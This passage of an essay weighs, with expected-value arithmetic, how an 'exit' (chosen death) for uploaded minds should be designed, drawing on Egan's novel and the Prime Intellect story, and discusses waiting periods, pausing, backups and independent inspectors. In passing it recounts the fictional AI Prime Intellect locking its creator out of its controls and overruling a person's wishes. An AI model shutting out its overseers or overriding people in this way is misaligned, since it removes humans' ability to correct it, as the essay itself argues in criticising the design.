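The first figure is 90% of 5,000 minus 10% of 60,000. With an exit, the bad life subtracts only 60 units instead of 60,000, so the expected loss from it is 10% of 60, or 6 units.

Refusing the offer is worth 400 units to the forty-year-old woman. If the chance of a bad life is 10%, she should therefore accept only if there is an exit. Without an exit, she should refuse whenever the chance of a bad life is above about 7%, even if she is certain to survive the scan.

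Some contented residents would leave by mistake, perhaps during a passing depression. When the chance of a bad life is 10%, these mistakes hardly affect the comparison. Even if every contented resident left by mistake on her first day, the expected value would be −6, still much better than −1,500.

If the chance of a bad life is 1%, mistakes matter a great deal. If m is the share of contented residents who leave by mistake at the start, the expected value with an exit is 4,950 × (1 − m) − 0.6, which is more than 4,350 only if m is below about 12%. Suppose that 15% of residents left, as in Egan's novel, and that only 1% had bad lives. Then 14 of every 99 contented residents, or about 14%, would have left by mistake. That is slightly above the limit, so a utilitarian would have to restrict the exit or close it.

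If the chance of a bad life were 0.1%, the limit would be about 1.2%. So the utilitarian case for an open exit weakens as uploaded life becomes safer. A controller that wants to keep its residents therefore has a motive to claim that bad lives are very rare.

The limit is higher if people make their mistakes later. If mistaken departures were spread evenly over the thousand years, the average loss would be half as large, and with a 1% chance of a bad life the limit would rise to about 24%. A total utilitarian may not mind a mistake if the organisation can use the freed computer to run somebody equally happy, though the woman who left by mistake would still have lost her future.

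### Designing the exit

A good exit would prevent most mistakes without keeping miserable people waiting for long. The obvious method is a waiting period. With a 1% chance of a bad life, making people wait another year lowers welfare by an average of 0.6 units per resident, so it would be worthwhile even if it prevented only one mistake among 8,000 contented residents. But the whole loss falls on those who are suffering, each of whom would have to endure another year at −60. A shorter wait may work nearly as well, because Egan's Copies usually decide within hours of waking, and a few weeks would get most people past the initial shock.

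The organisation could also pause the woman, so that she felt nothing while somebody tried to fix whatever was wrong. Durham's Copy considers having himself suspended until computers are fast enough for people to visit him. But the woman couldn't reconsider while she was paused. If she was in despair when the organisation stopped her, she would be in the same despair when it restarted her, even a century later. Pausing is therefore useful if her circumstances are the problem, but a waiting period is better if the trouble is her mood.

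Backups could reverse a mistaken death, which no law for mortals can do. The organisation might store the woman as she was on the day she left, and restart her if it found out that she had been ill or that somebody had deceived her. She would then lose very little by the mistake. But if she had meant what she said, she would wake to find that the organisation had overruled her, as Prime Intellect overrules Caroline. Restoring her from a time before she was unhappy would be worse, because she wouldn't remember asking to leave and so couldn't object.

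All these methods rely on the organisation to operate the exit honestly. The woman can't test an exit without using it, and Durham's Copy only learned that his was broken when he pulled the lever. So she needs someone independent to inspect the mechanism.

The inspector would also need the power to make changes. Lawrence has watched Prime Intellect for nearly six hundred years, but it locked him out of its controls on its first day of godlike power, and since then he has been able to look at its mind but not change it. Roger Williams says Lawrence's real failure was building a machine that stops him from fixing what is wrong.

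One way to give an outsider real power would be to make the woman's computer run only if he renewed a permit every month. He could then let her die by not renewing it, whatever the organisation wanted, but he could also kill her by forgetting. If either of two outsiders could renew the permit, an accident would be much less likely, but either one could keep her alive against her will.

A defender of self-determination, such as Ronald Dworkin or the German judges, could accept a short wait and a check by an outsider that the woman's wish is free and lasting, as long as the outsider must release her if it is. She should also be able to refuse a pause and to have every backup destroyed.

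A utilitarian might agree to the same rules in a dangerous world and want stricter ones in a safe world. To set the rules, she would need to know how many people ask to die by mistake. She could restore a random sample of those who had died this way, treat any depression, and ask them a year later whether they were glad to be back. This would give her the figure, but it would also bring back some people who had meant it when they asked to die.
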